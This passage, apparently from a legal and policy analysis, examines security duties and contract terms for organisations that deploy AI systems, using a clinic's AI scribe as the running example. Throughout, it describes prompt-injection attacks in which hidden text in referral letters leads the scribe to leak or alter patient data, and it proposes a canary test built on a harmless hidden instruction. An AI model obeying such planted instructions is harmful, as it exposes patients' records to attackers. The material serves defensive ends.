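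| 8. Physical access | Restrict it, and lock records away | Matters little for a hosted model |
| 9. Monitoring | Check regularly that the programme works, and upgrade it | Could reveal an AI system opening records it does not need |
| 10. Review | Review security every year and after any material change in business practices | Giving an AI system new tools could be such a change |
| 11. Incidents | Document the response to each breach and review it afterwards | Needs logs of what the AI system did |
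| 12. Computer security | Control logins and access, encrypt data, monitor systems and install patches, where feasible | Limits the damage from an attack, but does not stop a model from following hidden instructions |

None of the twelve elements mentions AI, although attacks on AI were the main argument for the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 468 (Becker)* (2025) warns about prompts that extract training data and inputs that manipulate a model's behaviour. It concludes that organisations need "AI-specific security measures", including continuous monitoring for unusual model behaviour, but the bill requires only general monitoring. Becker also said the bill required incident response plans and AI security training. The text requires a review after each incident but no plan beforehand, and the security training it requires is general.

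Element 12 of the bill would have restricted access to records to "employees or contractors" who need them for their jobs. An AI agent is neither, so a hospital could have fully complied with this rule while its agent could read every patient's record. A risk assessment under element 3 would have caught this problem if done well. The bill would also have let the California Privacy Protection Agency write regulations, which could have filled such gaps.

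### The older rules behind the bill

SB 468 has nearly all the same elements as the Massachusetts Office of Consumer Affairs and Business Regulation's *201 CMR 17.00*, which has applied in full since March 2010, including locked storage and blocking a login after repeated failures. Texas adopted similar requirements in 2023 for data brokers, companies that handle personal data they did not collect directly from the people concerned. Much of SB 468 matches the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Data Brokers* chapter word for word, with "covered deployer" in place of "data broker".

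The rules differ mainly in who and what they cover. The Massachusetts regulation applies to anyone outside government who holds personal information about a resident of the state, including a one-person business. But it defines personal information narrowly, as a name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's licence or state identity card number, or a financial account number. It would not cover a clinic letter with a patient's name and diagnosis unless the letter also contained one of those numbers. SB 468 covered far fewer organisations but almost any information that someone could link to a person.

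Copying an established list helps because many companies already follow it, and because the ordinary failures it addresses, such as weak passwords and former employees' accounts, also expose AI systems. But a business that already complied in Massachusetts would have had little new to do in California, and none of the new work would have dealt with what makes AI different.

### What happened to SB 468

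The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 0 in April 2025. Mahoney (2025), in *Legislative Update and Authorization of CPPA Positions on Pending Legislation*, advised the California Privacy Protection Agency's board to support the bill if legislators gave the agency power to enforce it. The bill as written would have made each violation a deceptive practice under the state's Unfair Competition Law, with a penalty of up to $2,500.

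The California Hospital Association opposed the bill unless legislators exempted organisations already covered by health privacy law. It argued that hospitals would face duplicate, costly rules with no benefit to patients. The complaint about duplication was fair because the twelve elements are conventional, but it would have been much weaker against a bill that limited what an AI agent can read or do.

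In May 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee placed SB 468 on its suspense file, where it holds bills that would cost the state money. The state's Department of Justice had estimated that enforcing the bill would cost up to $600,000 a year. On 23 May the committee declined to release the bill. CalMatters gives no reason for the committee's decision and lists the bill as having formally failed on 2 February 2026.

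Under California law, a business that deploys AI and holds Californians' personal information still has a more general duty to maintain reasonable security suited to that information. It must also require the same by contract from outside companies to which it discloses the information. Under the state's Consumer Privacy Act, people can sue over some breaches that result from inadequate security.

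### Duties in force and duties to come

Very few security rules apply to every deployer. The table starts with the broadest ones.

| Rule | Which deployers | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | All deployers under the Act | Measures to develop staff's understanding of AI | Since February 2025 |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Any that handle personal data under EU or UK law | Security appropriate to the risk | Since May 2018 |
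| AI Act, Article 26 | Those using high-risk systems | Follow instructions, oversee, monitor and keep logs | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including health care | Cybersecurity measures that cover direct suppliers | In force through national laws |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and most other financial firms in the EU | Management of risks from technology suppliers | Since January 2025 |
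| US Safeguards Rule | Financial businesses that the Federal Trade Commission regulates, such as mortgage brokers | A security programme that includes oversight of service providers | In force |

**Article 32 of the GDPR** is the most important of these rules for the clinic because it applies whether or not the scribe is high-risk. Both the clinic and the scribe company must take technical and organisational measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art, the cost and the possible harm to people. The article mentions encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident and regular testing of the measures. It does not mention AI, but a clinic that assessed its passwords and ignored what the scribe can access would have trouble showing that its security was appropriate. Under Article 28, the clinic may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of their security.

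**AI Act, Article 26.** Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* reproduces this provision, which gives deployers several duties that affect security:

- They must use the system according to the provider's instructions.
- They must assign human oversight to people who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it.
- If they control the input data, they must make sure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.
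- They must monitor the system, and stop using it if they have reason to think that it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must then also alert the provider and the authorities.
- They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control those logs and no other law says otherwise.

Article 26 contains no separate duty to secure the system, so much of its effect on security depends on the provider's instructions. A hospital breaks the law if it connects a diagnostic tool to email when the instructions forbid it, but Article 26 gives the hospital little guidance if the instructions don't mention email. The duty to keep logs has a similar weakness, because a deployer that uses a system through a browser may not control any logs.

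Some deployers will never come under Article 26 for the systems they use, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt. The exemption in the amended Act (Council of the European Union, 2026) applies to a type and model of system, so it also covers copies sold later. A private hospital could therefore buy a diagnostic tool in 2030 and have no duties under Article 26, if the provider first sold that model in early 2028 and has not significantly changed its design. Buyers should ask for the date of first sale. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

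A deployer may also be unsure whether its system is high-risk. Duball reported in May 2026 that the European Commission's draft guidelines include examples for different uses (*European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

Article 4 of the Act applies to every deployer but requires much less. Under the July 2026 amendment, deployers do not have to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. A clinic could use its training to tell staff that a letter can contain instructions they cannot see, and whom to call about a strange draft.

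NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, requires organisations to consider the vulnerabilities of each direct supplier and the quality of its security practices. It normally applies to a hospital but not to a clinic with fewer than 50 staff and modest revenue. A hospital that uses an AI scribe must therefore assess the scribe company, which is its direct supplier. The model developer and the inference host are further up the supply chain, so the hospital will often depend on the scribe company to assess them.

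The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) goes further for financial firms, which must keep a register of their contracts for technology services and have an exit plan for any service that supports a critical or important function. A bank that relies on an AI assistant to process payments, for example, would need a plan for processing them without it. Financial firms remain responsible for complying with the law even when a supplier does the work.

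**The US Safeguards Rule.** The Code of Federal Regulations' *16 CFR 314.4* (2025) requires financial businesses to choose service providers that can protect customer information, bind them by contract to do so, and periodically assess them according to risk. SB 468 and the Massachusetts regulation include the first two steps but do not expressly require periodic assessment. That step may matter most for AI, because a supplier can replace its model or change how long it keeps prompts well after the customer signs the contract.

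### A security programme for one AI assistant

These laws leave most of the practical decisions to the deployer. Suppose the clinic's scribe can connect to the record system and has an optional feature that emails letters to patients. The following programme would suit the clinic. No law prescribes these exact measures, but together they would help the clinic show that its security was appropriate under Article 32.

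| Measure | Attack it limits | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| The scribe can open only the record of the patient being seen | Prompt injection or a stolen key that exposes other patients | The scribe opened the record of someone with no appointment |
| The supplier may not train models on the clinic's data | Extraction of training data | A draft contains another patient's details |
| The scribe can write drafts but cannot browse the web, send email or change other parts of the record | Prompt injection that sends data out or alters treatment | The scribe's account contacted an unknown address or changed a prescription |
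| A clinician approves each letter and its recipient | Prompt injection that changes a letter or redirects it | A letter left without an approval, or clinicians approve long drafts within seconds |
| Each key that the supplier holds is limited and has an expiry date | Theft of keys from the supplier | Someone used a key from an unfamiliar location, or an expired key still works |
| The clinic keeps its own logs | Intrusions that would otherwise go unnoticed | A test action does not appear in the log |
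| The clinic can cut the supplier off without its help | Any attack that comes through the supplier | In a drill, the supplier's access still works afterwards |

#### Data and actions

The clinic should set these limits in the record system and not in the scribe's written instructions, which an attacker's text may override.

The clinic needs to decide separately whether the scribe can read referral letters from outside, since they are the easiest route for hidden instructions. Blocking them is safest. If clinicians need the scribe to summarise these letters, the clinic could allow this while the email feature is off. Hidden text could then spoil a draft but couldn't make the scribe send anything out.

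The clinic can also create a record for an invented patient whom nobody has reason to look up. If the scribe's account opens that record outside a planned test, something is wrong. The check takes almost no effort and does not require anyone to understand the model.

#### Human approval

Staff approval works best for a small number of actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a letter or changing a medication. If the scribe asks for permission at every step, staff will soon click without reading. The approval screen should show the recipient's address and the full text that will leave the clinic. Ordinary software should generate this screen, because a compromised model could describe its own action misleadingly.

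The clinic should check from time to time that clinicians' review of the letters still works. If clinicians have approved 500 letters in a row without changing a word, it is more likely that they have stopped reading them than that the scribe is excellent.

#### Keys

The clinic should list every key, password and connection that lets the supplier into its systems. For the scribe, these might be an account in the record system, a link to the clinic's staff login service and permission to read the appointment calendar. For each one, the clinic should record what it gives access to, who at the clinic can cancel it and when it expires.

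A supplier's key can be more dangerous than a staff password. An intruder who steals it from the scribe company can read the clinic's records without attacking the clinic, and the intrusion will look like the scribe's normal activity. The clinic can reduce this risk by accepting the key only from the supplier's own network addresses and by making sure no other product uses the same key.

The clinic will never see some other keys, such as the one the scribe company uses to send requests to its inference host. It can only ask how the company protects them.

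#### Logs

The log should record staff logins, each record and document the scribe opened, each tool it used, each approval, and any change to settings or keys. It should also include the model version in use, if the supplier discloses it. The scribe's account must not be able to edit or delete these entries.

Twelve months is a sensible time to keep this log. It is double the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems, and it lets a yearly security review cover the whole year. A supplier may delete its own records after 30 days or less, so the clinic should copy the ones it needs about once a week.

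The clinic can usually delete full transcripts and prompts much sooner, once a clinician has approved the letter. If hidden text in a referral letter caused a problem, the clinic can still investigate, because the referral letter will be in the patient's record and the log will show that the scribe opened it. The clinic would lose some evidence, including exactly what the model wrote before anyone corrected it.

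An empty list of alerts can mean no attacks or broken alerts. Once a month, someone should use the scribe to open the invented patient's record and check that the log entry appears and that the alert reaches a person. The same record can hold a letter with a harmless hidden instruction, such as one to add the word "pineapple" to the draft. If the word appears, the scribe follows hidden text, but a draft without it shows only that one simple attack failed. This test is worth repeating whenever the supplier changes the model.

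#### Cutting the supplier off

The clinic may have to act before it knows what has happened, and the supplier may be unreachable or still have an intruder in its systems. Staff should therefore be able to do the following by themselves:

1. Disable the scribe's account in the record system.
2. Cancel every key and connection on the list, and end any sessions that are still open, since a session can outlast the password that started it.
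3. Remove or block the app on the clinic's computers.
4. Save the logs, including any that the supplier's website still lets the clinic download.
5. Go back to typing or ordinary dictation.

A clinic that has never practised cutting off its supplier may find that only one person knows how to do it, or that nobody can write letters without the AI scribe. Two drills a year would reveal either problem. Cutting off the supplier stops further access, but it does not recover data already copied or delete what the supplier holds.

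### Can small deployers do this?

The main objection to security duties for deployers is that a small organisation cannot judge whether a model is secure. It has no access to the weights and no staff who could attack the model as a determined intruder would. Even the developers' test results are hard to interpret, since the rate at which attacks succeed depends on the setting and the number of attempts. If the law requires a six-person clinic to assess its model, the clinic will probably sign a form its supplier wrote.

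This is a good argument against making small deployers assess models, but it does not apply to most of the programme above. The clinic can turn off email without knowing how often hidden instructions work. Nobody upstream can make that decision for it, because only the clinic knows which records the scribe needs and which features its clinicians would miss.

Limiting the scribe's access can also protect more records than improving its model. Suppose that 2% of injection attempts succeed and that each success exposes every record the scribe can open. If it can open 8,000 records, each attempt exposes 160 on average. A model that cuts the success rate to 0.5% reduces this to 40. Keeping the original model but limiting the scribe to one record reduces it to 0.02. These numbers are invented, but the difference is so large that the conclusion does not depend on the exact rates. An attacker who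 kept trying could still reach one patient after another.

Lawmakers have adapted security duties to small organisations. The Massachusetts regulation takes a business's size and resources into account, and the state publishes a checklist that restates it as questions for small businesses. The Safeguards Rule exempts businesses with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers from some requirements, though not from overseeing their service providers. Exempting small businesses altogether, as SB 468 mostly would have done, is harder to defend, because a small clinic's records are as sensitive as a large hospital's.

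The reply to the objection also has limits, because a deployer controls permissions only if the product lets it. Some products may connect to either the whole record system or none of it, and a clinic has little power to demand a better option. Careful permissions also don't protect transcripts that the scribe company or its host already holds. The clinic can reduce that risk only by sending less data and choosing suppliers that delete it quickly.

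The law should therefore make small deployers responsible for what they control: data, permissions, approvals, keys, logs and the ability to disconnect. Developers should have to provide the settings that make this possible, make the safest ones the default, and explain their test results in terms a buyer can use. Article 32 of the GDPR is flexible enough for an authority to apply it this way, but a clinic can't tell from its wording where to start. If the scribe can only be given access to the whole record system or none of it, the clinic should give it no access and let it draft from the transcript alone.

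## What the contract between developer and deployer should settle

A clinic can limit what its AI scribe reads and does, but it can't inspect the scribe company's servers or make the company keep logs unless their contract allows it. Legislation leaves much of this to the parties. Article 32 of the GDPR, for example, requires appropriate security but doesn't specify how long a supplier must keep its logs, how early it must announce a new model, or who pays to notify patients after a breach. If the parties disagree, a court or arbitrator will look first at the contract, and will rarely release a business from unfavorable terms it accepted.

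A contract only divides responsibility between the companies that sign it. The clinic keeps its legal duties to patients and authorities whatever its supplier has promised, and a cap on liability does not bind a patient who never agreed to it.

### Terms that the law requires

Article 28 of the GDPR applies whenever a processor handles personal data for a controller, so it covers the clinic's contract with the scribe company. The contract must describe the data and the purpose of the processing. It must also require the company to follow the clinic's documented instructions, keep the data confidential and secure, help the clinic with its duties after a breach, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. The company needs the clinic's authorisation to use subcontractors and remains liable to the clinic for what they do with the data. Article 28 doesn't set a deadline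 in hours for reporting a breach, mention logs, or cover incidents that don't involve personal data.

Article 30 of DORA covers contracts between financial firms and their technology suppliers. A supplier must help with an incident free of charge or at a price agreed beforehand. If the service supports a critical or important function, the supplier must also report developments that could materially affect the service, and give the firm and its regulators broad rights of access and audit. The law therefore gives a bank many of the terms that a clinic would have to negotiate.

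**Article 25(4) of the AI Act** applies between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, including model developers. They must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. If the scribe were high-risk, the scribe company could rely on this to ask its model supplier for security test results. The clinic would benefit only indirectly, because Article 25(4) does not cover contracts between providers and deployers.

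### What four suppliers offer

Suppliers usually have a main agreement, which covers price and liability, and a data processing addendum, which covers security and personal data. In the example, the scribe company accepts these terms from its model supplier, and the clinic signs a separate contract with the scribe company.

The table compares four large suppliers, two of which (Microsoft and Google) also host other companies' models. Its sources are OpenAI's addendum (2025), in effect since January 2026, Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), Microsoft's April 2025 addendum (2025), and Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*. Microsoft released a newer edition in November 2026, so its customers should check for changes.

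| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security promised | "Reasonable and appropriate" measures | A detailed list, including encryption and a yearly penetration test | Measures that comply with ISO 27001, 27002 and 27018 | Measures set out in an appendix |
| Notifiable incident | Breach at OpenAI or a company acting for it | Breach of Anthropic's security | Breach of security while Microsoft processes the data | Breach of Google's security |
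| Time for notice | Without undue delay | 48 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Incidents without personal data | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if they affect customer data | Covered in its Chrome terms if they affect customer data |
| Customer's own audit | Once a year at its own cost, where the law requires | Normally once a year at its own cost | At its own cost, if standard reports don't meet its legal needs | As the GDPR requires |
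| Liability cap | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees | Depends on the main agreement | 12 months' payments for the Gemini API |

The Google column also uses Google's *Data Processing Amendment to Chrome Agreements* for the definition of an incident. The liability caps come from Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and from *OpenAI Business Terms* and *Aggregate Liability Cap* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

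Microsoft's 72 hours may start later than a customer expects. According to Microsoft's *Security incident management overview*, the period begins when Microsoft officially declares an incident. Sharp (2026) points out in *What “72 Hours” Actually Commits Microsoft To* that the contract doesn't limit the time between detecting a possible incident and declaring one. Sharp adds that Microsoft's guidance for Azure lets it withhold a notice that it believes would increase the risk to other customers. A customer could reply that the contract refers to Microsoft becoming aware of a breach and that a help page can't change this, but neither side would want to argue about it during a breach.

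Anthropic has the shortest deadline but defines an incident narrowly. The definition refers to Anthropic's own security, so an intrusion at one of its subcontractors might not count. OpenAI expressly includes its subcontractors but sets no deadline.

These definitions also fit attacks on AI badly. An attack like EchoLeak, which sent data out through Microsoft's own software, would probably count as a breach of Microsoft's security. But if hidden text in a referral letter makes the model send patient details out through the scribe company's email tool, the model supplier may have no duty to report it, because nobody has broken into the supplier's systems. The supplier may also have no duty to report a thief's use of the scribe company's access key, or a serious vulnerability that it discovers but nobody has exploited. Customers, however, must promptly tell Anthropic and Microsoft if they believe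 someone has compromised their accounts.

The scribe company should also read the schedules at the end of each addendum. Health data is a "special category" under the GDPR, but Anthropic's schedule lists "None" under special categories. OpenAI's schedule states that customers do not intend to send sensitive data, except where a user includes it unexpectedly. A company that routinely sends transcripts of medical consultations needs a schedule that lists health data, because Article 28 requires the contract to state the type of data.

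Coverage can also depend on the feature. In August 2026 SAMexpert, which advises on software licensing, reported that Microsoft's addendum excludes Web IQ, a set of tools that lets AI applications draw on the web. Coverage can depend on how the customer gets access to the model, too. Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?* explains that customers who use Claude through another company's platform come under that platform's terms. The notice period for the same model can therefore differ between platforms.

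OpenAI asks for much more when it is the customer. Its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) require suppliers to report actual and suspected incidents within 48 hours, whether or not they involve personal data. Suppliers must also report vulnerabilities promptly, give advance notice of changes that could affect security, hand over audit logs on request, and keep intrusion detection logs for at least a year. Some of the difference is fair, since a company with an enormous number of customers can't warn all of them about every suspicious login. But OpenAI could warn the customers whose data might be involved, and its demands on suppliers show that it considers such terms workable.

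### Clauses to ask for

The table lists what the clinic should seek from the scribe company, and what the scribe company should seek from its own suppliers.

| Clause | What to ask for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of incident | Any actual or reasonably suspected harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the customer's data, keys or fine-tuned models, including through prompt injection or a subcontractor | More false alarms |
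| Notice period | 24 hours from a reasonable suspicion, by email and telephone to a security contact | The first notice will be incomplete |
| Logs | Event records for 12 months, which the customer can download | The logs also need protection |
| Subcontractors | A list of who holds which data, 30 days' notice of changes, and the same security terms for all of them | The supplier can't replace a subcontractor as quickly |
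| Testing | Permission to attack the customer's own product using invented data, and the supplier's test results | The supplier has to distinguish testers from attackers |
| Model changes | 30 days' notice, a version number, new test results and 90 days' continued access to the old version | The supplier has to secure two versions at once |
| Investigation | A named contact, preserved evidence, free help and a written explanation of the cause | The supplier may worry that its explanation will support claims against it |
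| Cost of notifying people | The company whose failure caused the breach pays, under a separate and higher cap | Higher prices |

Suppliers will report suspicions early only if doing so is safe for them. The contract should therefore state that a notice is not an admission of fault, as Anthropic's and Microsoft's terms do. It also needs a separate clause for serious vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited yet.

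**Testing.** The scribe company may need express permission to test its own product for prompt injection. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement prohibits customers from bypassing protective measures or safety mitigations, and Anthropic's terms prohibit reverse engineering. Neither company probably meant to stop customers from testing their own products, but a tester who hides instructions in a letter could arguably break such a rule. Anthropic will provide a summary of its latest penetration test on request. That test checks for ways into Anthropic's systems, so the scribe company should also ask for prompt injection test results, including the test setting and the number of attempts.

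**Model changes.** The same edition of OpenAI's agreement required the company to notify customers of updates that materially reduced what the service could do, and customers then had five business days to decide whether to leave. A more capable model is not always harder to attack, so the contract should require notice before any change of model version, except for urgent security fixes, which the supplier can announce afterwards.

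A customer's right to object to a new subcontractor is often weak. Anthropic treats customers who do not object within 15 days as having consented. In May 2026 Microsoft cut its notice for new subcontractors that support AI functions from six months to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026). Customers can disable the new subcontractor until at least six months after the notice. That option is more useful to a clinic than the right to cancel, because cancelling one product in a Microsoft suite means cancelling the whole suite, possibly including the clinic's email.

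The scribe company has to pass such notices on. An earlier edition of Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* requires customers that are themselves processors to forward notices of incidents and new subcontractors. BRYTER's *Addendum Claude* (2026), a draft from a software company whose product can run on Claude, takes another approach and sets out data protection terms for that one model in a separate addendum.

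**Who pays.** A liability cap of 12 months' fees can leave nearly the whole loss with companies that did nothing wrong. Suppose a breach at an inference host exposes transcripts from 100 clinics, and each clinic spends $20,000 on letters and a helpline, for a total of $2 million. Each clinic pays the scribe company $5,000 a year, the scribe company pays the host $60,000 a year, and both contracts have a 12-month cap.

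| Company | Pays out | Recovers | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clinics | $2,000,000 | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Scribe company | $500,000 | $60,000 | $440,000 |
| Host | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |

The host caused the breach but bears 3% of the cost. If the clinics negotiated a higher cap with the scribe company alone, they would mostly shift the loss to that company, which did not cause the breach either and might go bankrupt. The scribe company also needs a higher cap from the host, or insurance to cover the difference.

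The contract should also classify notification costs as direct losses. Anthropic's terms exclude indirect losses, and the companies could dispute whether the cost of a helpline is indirect. OpenAI's supplier terms avoid this by listing the costs OpenAI can recover, including legally required notices, call centres and credit monitoring, although the supplier's overall liability cap still applies.

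The contract should also address indemnities, which are promises to cover claims by outsiders. Anthropic's indemnity covers intellectual property claims but not security failures. In return, the customer must cover claims against Anthropic that relate to the data the customer submits, and the cap does not limit this obligation. The customer is exempt if Anthropic's own breach of the agreement or the law gave rise to the claim, but the customer might have to prove that it did.

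### Deleting data and keeping evidence

An intruder can't steal prompts that the host has already deleted. Suppose the scribe company sends 60 drafts a day to its host, and an intruder has access to the host's systems for six days. If the host stores prompts for 30 days, the intruder can reach 1,800 stored drafts on the first day and another 360 over the six days. If the host stores none, only those 360 are at risk, and the intruder has to capture them as they pass through.

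The host then has to work out which of the 360 drafts the intruder captured, without copies to examine. If it also lacks records of who entered its machines and what they ran, it can't rule out any draft. The clinic may have to warn hundreds of patients even if the intruder saw only five drafts, or it may wrongly assume that nobody saw any.

Prompt injection causes a different problem, because the prompt contains the evidence. If an agent read a malicious web page that the attacker has since changed, the deleted prompt may have held the only copy of the hidden instructions. Without that copy, the developer can't study the attack or check whether it also worked on other customers.

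The solution is to set separate retention periods for separate kinds of record.

| Record | What it can show | Suggested retention |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | The exact text that the model received and wrote | None at the host |
| Request records: time, key, model version, amount of text and a request number | Which requests passed through during an intrusion | 12 months at the host |
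| Administrative records: logins, new keys and staff access to machines | How the intruder got in and what they could reach | 12 months at the host |
| Web pages and other outside text that an agent read | Hidden instructions | 30 days in the scribe company's own storage |

The scribe company or the clinic can keep the list that links request numbers to patients. The host's records then need no names, and an intruder who steals those records learns little about anyone's health. A contract that promises "zero data retention" should specify which records that covers, since a supplier could use the phrase to justify keeping no logs.

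The contract also needs a preservation clause. If either company suspects an incident, the supplier should stop deleting records for the affected account, copy the relevant ones to restricted storage, and delete them when the investigation ends. The GDPR allows this because a company can keep personal data for as long as a legitimate purpose requires. It would not justify keeping every transcript for a year in case one turned out to be useful. If the supplier normally deletes records after 30 days and the clinic discovers an attack 45 days after it happened, the records of the attack will already be gone.

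A clinic that cancels its contract after a breach may lose evidence, because the supplier may then delete the clinic's data. Anthropic deletes customer data within 30 days of the end of an agreement, with exceptions that include data needed to resolve disputes with the customer. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement also set 30 days, unless the law required retention or the customer had agreed otherwise in writing. Microsoft keeps most stored data available for 90 days so that customers can extract it. The clinic should cut off the supplier's access at once, ask it in writing to preserve the records, and end the contract only after getting copies of the ones it needs.

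### Deployers that can't negotiate

The scribe company may be more willing to negotiate than a large supplier, but it can't promise terms its own suppliers refuse. If its host takes three days to disclose a breach, the scribe company can at best tell the clinic within hours of hearing about it.

A small deployer, such as a clinic, can still choose between standard contracts. It should ask who hosts each supplier's model, how soon the supplier reports a suspected breach, and whether customers can download the logs. The answers should go into an annex to the contract, since standard terms often exclude promises made elsewhere. The terms may also make disputes expensive to pursue. Anthropic's terms, for example, require arbitration, which takes place in Dublin for customers in the UK and most of Europe. The deployer is therefore better off with rights it can use without a dispute, such as being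 able to export the logs itself.

Model clauses would save small deployers the cost of writing their own and make unusual terms easier to spot. Sharp mentions a model agreement used by US school districts, the National Data Privacy Agreement, which requires notice within 72 hours of confirming an incident. A supplier that has signed it with one district can offer the same terms to others, so a small district can benefit from a large one's bargaining power. Health bodies could create a similar agreement for clinics. But model clauses are voluntary, and the four suppliers in the comparison still use their own addenda even though the European Commission published standard clauses for Article 28 contracts in 2021.

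Mandatory minimum terms would bind even suppliers that refuse model clauses. The main objection is that they would also apply to small companies like the scribe maker, which would pass the cost on to clinics. Suppliers might also treat the minimum as all they need to offer. These are good reasons to keep the minimum terms few and to choose ones the industry already accepts. Anthropic notifies its customers within 48 hours, and OpenAI requires the same of its suppliers, so a legal limit of 48 hours for any incident affecting a customer's data would be realistic. The law should also require suppliers to keep event records for a fixed period, preserve evidence on request and help with investigations at no extra charge. It should leave the liability cap to the parties, because a suitable amount depends on how many records the supplier holds and what insurance it can buy.

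## Passing word of a breach or flaw between developer and deployer

An inference host that suffers a breach may not know which clinics' patients it has exposed, or even that those clinics exist. It knows its customer, the scribe company, which in turn knows the clinics, so warnings tend to pass from each company to its direct customers. Warnings also need to go in the other direction, because a clinician may be the first to see a strange draft, and only the scribe company or the model developer can change the product for everyone else.

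### Existing duties to tell another company

Where a contract sets no notice period, the companies depend on laws that legislators mostly wrote for other purposes.

| Rule | Who tells whom | Trigger | Time limit | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33(2) | Processor tells controller | A personal data breach | Without undue delay | Not specified |
| California's breach statute | Holder of data tells its owner or licensee | Someone without authority acquired personal information, or the holder reasonably believes so | Immediately after discovery | Not specified |
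| US health-data rule (HIPAA) | Supplier tells health care provider | A breach of unsecured patient information | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery | The people affected, where possible, and other facts the provider must give them |
| US bank service-provider rule | Supplier tells bank | An incident that disrupts a service, or probably will, for four hours or more | As soon as possible | Not specified |
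| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14(8) | Manufacturer tells users | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | No fixed limit | The vulnerability or incident and, where necessary, what users can do |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer tells provider | A risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or a serious incident | Without undue delay for a risk; immediately for a serious incident | Not specified |
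| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13(6) | Manufacturer tells the maker of a component | A vulnerability in the component | On identifying it | The vulnerability, and any fix the manufacturer has developed |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as passed | Developer tells known deployers, other developers and the attorney general | Evidence that a high-risk system has caused discrimination | Without unreasonable delay, and within 90 days | Known or foreseeable risks of discrimination |

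#### Downstream

According to guidance on the GDPR from the EU's data protection authorities, the scribe company, as processor, only needs to establish that a breach has occurred before it tells the clinic. The clinic, as controller, then assesses the risk. The guidance recommends that the processor notify the controller promptly and send further details in stages. A processor with several affected customers must tell each of them.

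Article 33(2) doesn't list what the scribe company's notice to the clinic must contain. But the clinic's own report to the authority has to describe the breach, the approximate number of people and records, the likely consequences and the response. The clinic can get most of these facts only from the scribe company, which Article 28 obliges to help.

The American rules differ most in what they expect a supplier to prove. California's statute applies when the holder reasonably believes that someone has acquired the data. The health-data rule goes further and presumes a breach when someone obtains or uses patient information without permission, unless the company can show a low probability of compromise. Its 60-day limit is very long. The same law also says suppliers' contracts must require them to report security incidents, but it sets no deadline in hours.

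The bank rule, in force since 2022, is meant to keep services running. A supplier must alert a contact the bank has chosen if the supplier's service fails, or is likely to fail, for long enough. The rule might not require notice if a thief copied a bank's prompts without slowing the service.

Since September 2026, Article 14(8) of the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, national cybersecurity teams may inform users themselves if the manufacturer doesn't do so in time. These rules do little for customers of a hosted model, which the Act normally doesn't cover.

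#### Upstream

Under Article 26(5) of the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. According to Springlex's copy of the article, if the deployer can't reach the provider, the rules on how providers report serious incidents apply to the deployer. A clinic, for example, would need to know this in advance, since it could have to write a report it had expected its supplier to write.

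The AI Act's reporting duties cover only high-risk systems and have not taken effect yet, so the Act doesn't currently require a clinic to tell the supplier if its AI scribe follows instructions in hidden text.

Article 13(6) of the Cyber Resilience Act is broader in one respect, because it covers vulnerabilities that nobody has exploited. If the scribe company builds an open-weight model into its app and finds a flaw in the code that loads the model, it must report the flaw to whoever maintains that code and, as Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) explains, share any patch it has written. This duty begins on 11 December 2027. It probably won't cover a flaw in another company's standard hosted model, which is not part of the app.

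#### Colorado's model

Colorado's AI Act concerned discrimination, not security, but its notice duty was usefully designed. A developer that found a problem in its own tests, or received a credible report of one from a deployer, had to notify every deployer it knew of, so one hospital's discovery could have protected the others.

Ninety days is much too long for a security notice, because an attacker can reuse a successful method the same day. The duty is also legally unsettled, since Colorado's legislature postponed the Act's start to 30 June 2026 and considered proposals to replace it. Developers should check the current text before relying on the 2024 version.

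### Gaps between the duties

A company may know that someone exploited a flaw but not whether that person took personal data. If a host stores no prompts and keeps poor records of access to its machines, it may never find out. It could then argue that Article 33(2) doesn't apply yet, although its customers would want to replace their keys at once.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a vulnerability to be reported only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited it, whether or not personal data is involved. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) explains that a flaw found in a security audit does not trigger mandatory reporting. A flaw like EchoLeak in an installed product would not require a notice under Article 14(8) if only researchers had exploited it. Not telling customers does little harm when the supplier can fix the flaw on its own servers, as Microsoft did, but it matters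 more when customers have to change a setting to protect themselves.

An attack on one deployer can also threaten the others. If a clinic finds hidden instructions in a referral letter, every other clinic that uses the same AI scribe needs to know. Even for a high-risk system, Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires the clinic to inform only the provider and the authorities. The provider must inform other deployers when it corrects a system that it has reason to think does not comply with the Act. But it could decide that its system complies and that the letter was just a successful attack, and so not inform them.

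News is even less likely to pass between competing developers. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect both companies' models. A researcher who finds such a flaw may have to fill in a separate form for each developer.

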